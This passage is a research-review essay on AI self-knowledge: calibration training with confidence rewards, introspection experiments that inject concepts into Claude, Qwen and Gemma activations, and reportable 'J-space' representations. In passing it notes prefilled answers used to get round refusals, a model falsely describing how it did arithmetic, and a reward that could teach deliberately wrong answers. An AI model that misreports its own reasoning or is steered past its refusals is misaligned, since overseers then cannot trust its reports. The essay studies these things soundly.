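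The correctness term is essential because, if training rewarded only calibration, the model could learn to give deliberately wrong answers. An honest guess with 30% confidence would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For many questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares training with and without the calibration term, and with and without a written analysis of uncertainty. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

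| Reward | Written analysis | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| With calibration | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| With calibration | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |

The first model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. We would expect these results if it stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer.

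Adding the calibration term without the written analysis removed most of the calibration error. Accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower, and answers were 21 tokens longer. The written analysis reduced the error further but made answers 2.7 times as long as the first model's. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such an analysis barely helped. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the model for getting its confidence right, although writing about uncertainty took most of the extra computation.

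On six other datasets, the model trained with the calibration term and written analysis was slightly more accurate than the one trained only on correctness (56.2% against 53.9%) and had less than half the calibration error (0.21 against 0.46). The base model's error was 0.40, so reinforcement learning on correctness alone had made calibration worse on unfamiliar tasks. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model trained with the calibration term sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

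Similar training on mathematics left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9%, and reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A variant that first learned from examples of written uncertainty analysis was the best calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues suspect that learning from the examples made it forget other skills. Teaching a model to assess itself can therefore make it worse at other tasks, even if the assessment takes little capacity.

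Other experiments improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's confidence in its tokens as the reward, and tested it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence ones without harming its reasoning. Its analysis of the activations suggests that the pretrained model already had the signal, and that training mainly improved how the model expressed it in words. That would explain why accuracy suffers so little. The planned experiment in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* had a negative result, however, so such training doesn't always work at the first attempt.

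### How much the scoring rule matters

An invented example shows how the reward determines what this knowledge is worth. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it can only know that it is right 60% of the time. The table gives its best average score per question under three rules:

| Scoring rule | Can't tell them apart | Can tell them apart | Gain |
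|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The same, but −1 for a wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Under the first rule the model should answer everything, so tracking which answers are doubtful gains it nothing. If this tracking used any capacity at all, a model without it would be favoured. Under the other two rules the tracking is worth having unless it takes up a lot of capacity, and in Damani and colleagues' experiments it seems to have taken up little. The second rule only rewards a model for tracking whether its chance of being correct is above or below 50%, whereas the third rewards a precise estimate of that chance, much as the joint-angle filter benefited from tracking the size of its own error.

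Even all-or-nothing scoring can reward doubt if the model can act on it before giving its final answer, for example by checking a step or trying another method. Damani and colleagues also had their model answer each question several times. Weighting the answers by their stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote. So training for task success can favour knowledge of one's own reliability when the task lets the model use that knowledge. When a model has only one chance to answer and is not penalised for a wrong answer, the same training favours a confident guess.

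## Whether language models recognise their internal states as internal states

A language model that declines to answer a question because a name is unfamiliar uses information about its own knowledge. But it may not represent this unfamiliarity as a state of its own, just as a person can hesitate over a name without thinking about her memory.

A model's statements about itself can't settle whether it recognises its internal states as internal states. Chatbots readily write sentences that sound like opaque self-knowledge, such as "I am a language model and I can make mistakes", but their training text contains many descriptions of language models, and developers train them to describe themselves this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model can correctly call itself a transformer-based language model without inspecting its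 own architecture. A different kind of network trained on the same text would make the same claim, and it would be wrong. Even a true claim of this kind resembles the always-on pixel in the catching game. It applies equally to every answer, so the model can't use it alone to work out which answers to doubt.

Reports about temporary states have the same problem. Training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can write "I keep thinking about the sea" whether or not its activations have anything to do with the sea.

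For a report to be more than repetition, the internal state must cause it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The report should also present the state as a state, as in "I have a thought about bread" rather than "Bread is delicious." Lindsey adds that the state must not cause the report by way of the model's own words. A model that has mentioned bread four times can infer from the transcript that it is preoccupied with bread, as any other reader could. To pass the functional test, the model must also use the information to guide what it does, not only to answer questions about itself.

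### Injecting a thought

Lindsey, of Anthropic, tested Claude models by giving them internal states whose content he knew. His results first appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic summarised them for general readers in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). To find the pattern of activations for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials he added the "bread" pattern to the activations at one layer.

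A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected a thought, and only then named the right concept. The order matters because an injection makes a model more likely to say the concept's word anyway, and the model could then notice the oddity in its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Lindsey also found that the injections did not make Opus 4.1 more inclined to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

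Most trials failed, however. After one injection, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept was affecting what the model wrote even as the model denied that it was there. Stronger injections could make the model lose track of what it was. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Success was even rarer when Lindsey did not explain the experiment and only asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual. In that test, 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

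### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell its own words from words inserted into its answer. This ability is useful because users can write part of a chatbot's answer for it, often to get round its refusals. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

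But if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the inserted answer, did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the word with a record of what it was about to say. If it had only judged from the text whether "bread" was a likely answer, the injection would have made no difference.

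This comes closer to passing the functional test, because the model uses information about its earlier state to disown a word. But it questions only the word and treats the record of its earlier state as accurate. When Lindsey falsified that record, the model defended the false version. Its self-model of its intentions is therefore mostly transparent. In one case, though, the model gave its reason for saying "bread" and then backed away from that reason, calling it bizarre, which may be a weak form of doubt about the record.

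Injected thoughts were easiest to detect about two thirds of the way through the network, while the test with inserted words worked best slightly past the middle. Lindsey concludes that introspection in these models is probably a collection of narrow abilities rather than a single general one.

### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of the injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection.

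Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If a model could identify the content of an injection, its wrong guesses for "justice" should at least include related words like "law". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The models may guess correctly only because the injection pushes them towards the word.

Control questions show that injections also produce false reports. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time. It also agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to either of these, so a bias towards yes doesn't explain the whole result. But at many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one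 itself.

Even a model that reliably detects changes to its internal states might not recognise them as internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's trials, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often mistook this for an injection, even when the instructions asked them to distinguish the two. They noticed something unusual but couldn't tell whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter those models' activations.

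Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires the model to represent its states as states. They compare this with reflection in programming languages, which Smith built into 3-Lisp. By contrast, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections without representing anything as a representation.

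The functional test is less demanding than this. Even a crude alarm would pass if it made the model discount the state that triggered it. In the injection experiments, the alarm makes the model answer yes, but the injected concept can still influence the rest of its response.

### How the alarm works

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects an injection. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features each respond weakly to a particular kind of unusual activity. Together they suppress a smaller group of later features, which the paper calls gates. The gates push the model towards answering "no", so it answers "yes" only if the earlier features suppress them enough.

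Resetting the gates to their values without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection, the same reset reduced the rate at which it could name the concept only from 57.7% to 46.2%. So the model detects an injection and names the concept through largely separate mechanisms.

This separation is a reason to be cautious about experiments whose prompts supply the "yes". *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that with such a prompt, one model named the injected word in 93 of 99 trials and another in 49 of 101. The paper notes that this doesn't show that a model can detect an intervention spontaneously.

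Gemma's circuit is more complicated than a rule based on activation size, because different concepts activate different evidence features. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise argues that reports of where an intervention took place depend on an intermediate stage rather than translating the disturbance directly into words. But an intermediate stage could represent that something doesn't fit without representing that thing as a state of the model. Some of Gemma's evidence features respond to exclamations and informal transitions in ordinary text. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injections during training, so the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. That purpose may have been to detect when a text takes an odd turn.

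### Adding one way and describing another

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the answer's approximate size, and another computes its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5.

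The routes that do the adding don't need to describe themselves, and there is no sign that they do. At that level, there is no self-model to be transparent or opaque. When asked how it added the numbers, the model does describe itself, but it falsely says that it carried the 1. This description most likely comes from the many explanations of addition in the training text, written by people who did carry the 1.

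Whether this description is a false self-model depends on whether the model uses it. Suppose the model can use a calculator. If it really carried digits, it should make more mistakes in sums with many carries, so it would make sense to use the calculator for those. If the model does choose sums for the calculator by counting carries, the schoolbook description guides its behaviour and is a false self-model. It is also a transparent one if the model can't learn from its mistakes that the description is wrong. If the description doesn't affect when the model uses the calculator, it is better seen as something the model says than as a self-model.

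The efficiency argument explains only part of this case. A network gains little from a record of how it adds, so the missing record isn't surprising. But a model without that record could still answer "I don't know" when asked how it arrived at 95. This model gave a confident false answer, probably because it had learned to produce the kind of explanation people give. That could happen even if an accurate record required no extra computation.

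People also make up explanations of their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson on this point. So a false explanation doesn't show that a system has no access to any of its internal states.

### Could an outsider do as well?

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person usually notices without having to observe her own behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether a language model's report must depend on such access to count as introspection.

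Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause it. They reject a model's account of its own creative writing as an example, but accept a model's inference of its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words) from text it has written.

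Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this standard is too easy to meet. They require introspection to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. In their experiments, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging other models'. Rambling text suggests a high temperature no matter which model wrote it.

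Other apparent successes fail for similar reasons. In one type of experiment, researchers label sentences according to a model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the words did at least as well as the models. When the labels no longer corresponded to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label.

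Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's knowledge of grammar shows in the probabilities it gives to sentences. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers about whether sentences are grammatical should match them better than they match a nearly identical model's probabilities. They found no such advantage. The probabilities guide what a model writes, but it doesn't seem to have special access to them when it answers questions about language.

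The main evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). They trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But models could not predict some features of their longer answers, and they were no better than other models at predicting when they would give in to a user's hints. The training also did not clearly improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge.

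Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may predict its answer by partly simulating it. This would explain why it has trouble with long answers, since the simulation has to fit into a forward pass. Such a model resembles the chess program that predicts its move by running a copy of itself. It has access that an outsider lacks, but it can use that access just by starting to answer the hypothetical question, without representing itself as a system that could be wrong.

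### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal representations that a model can report. For each word piece in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction of change in the activations would, on average across 1,000 texts, make the model more likely to say it, immediately or later. Combinations of a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space.

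In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the model answered, and when they replaced it with "rugby", the model named rugby. They then split the activation patterns for various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

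Models also use information that isn't in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but a similar change did not affect where the model broke its lines. In the rubber-hand illusion, what people say and how they move differ in a comparable way.

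The J-space can also reveal intermediate steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in that order at successively deeper layers. A model might therefore be able to report that it reached 21 first, even if it couldn't report how it added 4 and 17. If we apply Metzinger's definition loosely to a system that may not be conscious, this would be a degree of opacity, because earlier stages of processing are available. To pass the functional test, the model must also be able to treat the 21 as a result that might be wrong.

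A model can name the content of a representation without representing it as a representation. The "soccer" representation in the J-space is about soccer, so the model only has to name the sport to say which one it is thinking of. Some philosophers think that people learn about their own beliefs in a similar way. On their view, a person finds out whether she believes it will rain by considering the weather rather than her own mind.

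Some of the other words in the J-space are about thinking itself. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence. The J-space contained "orange", but also "thoughts", "imagine" and "focused". They also report that "damn" appeared when a model failed to follow an instruction to suppress a thought, and interpret this as a sign that the model was monitoring its own behaviour. These are the best hints here that a model represents its states as mental states, although words like "focused" could simply echo the instruction to concentrate.

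In another experiment relevant to the problem of inherited self-description, the researchers removed the most active J-space directions from certain layers of Sonnet 4.5. The model then wrote about its own stream of consciousness more mechanically, with much less language about experience. Its writing changed in the same way when it described a person opening a letter from someone she hadn't heard from in years. The model seems to describe its own experience with the same resources it uses to describe anyone else's, so vivid language about itself is weak evidence that it is reporting an internal state.

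### Does capability bring introspection?

Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, were also the best at detecting injected thoughts. But among the other Claude models, all of which predate Sonnet 4.5, performance did not correlate strongly with capability. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found a clearer trend in small open models. On one task that involved comparing injection strengths, three Gemma models of increasing size scored about 85%, 90% and 95%.

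*Don't Ask* (2026) found no such trend when models rated their own states numerically. Changing a state changed the ratings, but the ratings weren't specific to the state being asked about, and larger models' ratings were no more specific. So more capable models may be better at detecting injections without reporting on themselves more precisely.

The type of training matters at least as much as the model's size. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey said that the ability "emerged without training", presumably meaning training for this task. But pretraining alone did not produce it. Macar and colleagues found that the pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one.

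They also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. After training to imitate good answers, the model still couldn't tell whether there had been an injection. It could do so, modestly, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, although that training had a different purpose. The subject of the pairs made little difference. Perhaps comparing answers taught the model to say "no" by default unless evidence overrode it. This would fit the finding that Gemma's most important gate was much weaker before post-training.

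Post-training also suppresses this ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. Its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In another experiment, they trained a single fixed vector to add to the activations at one layer. Adding it raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in the vector's training, without increasing false alarms.

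Adding one list of numbers takes almost no computation, so computational load can't be the main reason Gemma normally fails to report so many injections. The network was already computing most of the necessary evidence. This counts against using the efficiency argument to explain these failures, although it doesn't show how much capacity the evidence takes up.

Training can also teach models to report how they make decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh considerations in particular ways, so that a model choosing a flat might value natural light three times as much as quiet. The models could then report these weights with some accuracy. Further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about decisions they had not been trained to make in this way.

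Such training can teach a shortcut in which an intervention produces the right words without the model using the state it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports a method that makes such shortcuts less common. It also reports some overlap between the components that detect anomalies and those that report signals that arise naturally in the model, so injection experiments may reveal something about undisturbed models too. The paper does not establish whether models have privileged access before this training.

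Plunkett and colleagues' models may be drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as they make it. This alone doesn't make the knowledge transparent. A woman who knows from experience that she overvalues sunny flats can correct for this without watching herself decide. Likewise, a model would pass the functional test if it used its knowledge of its weights to correct a bad choice, not just to describe how it chose.
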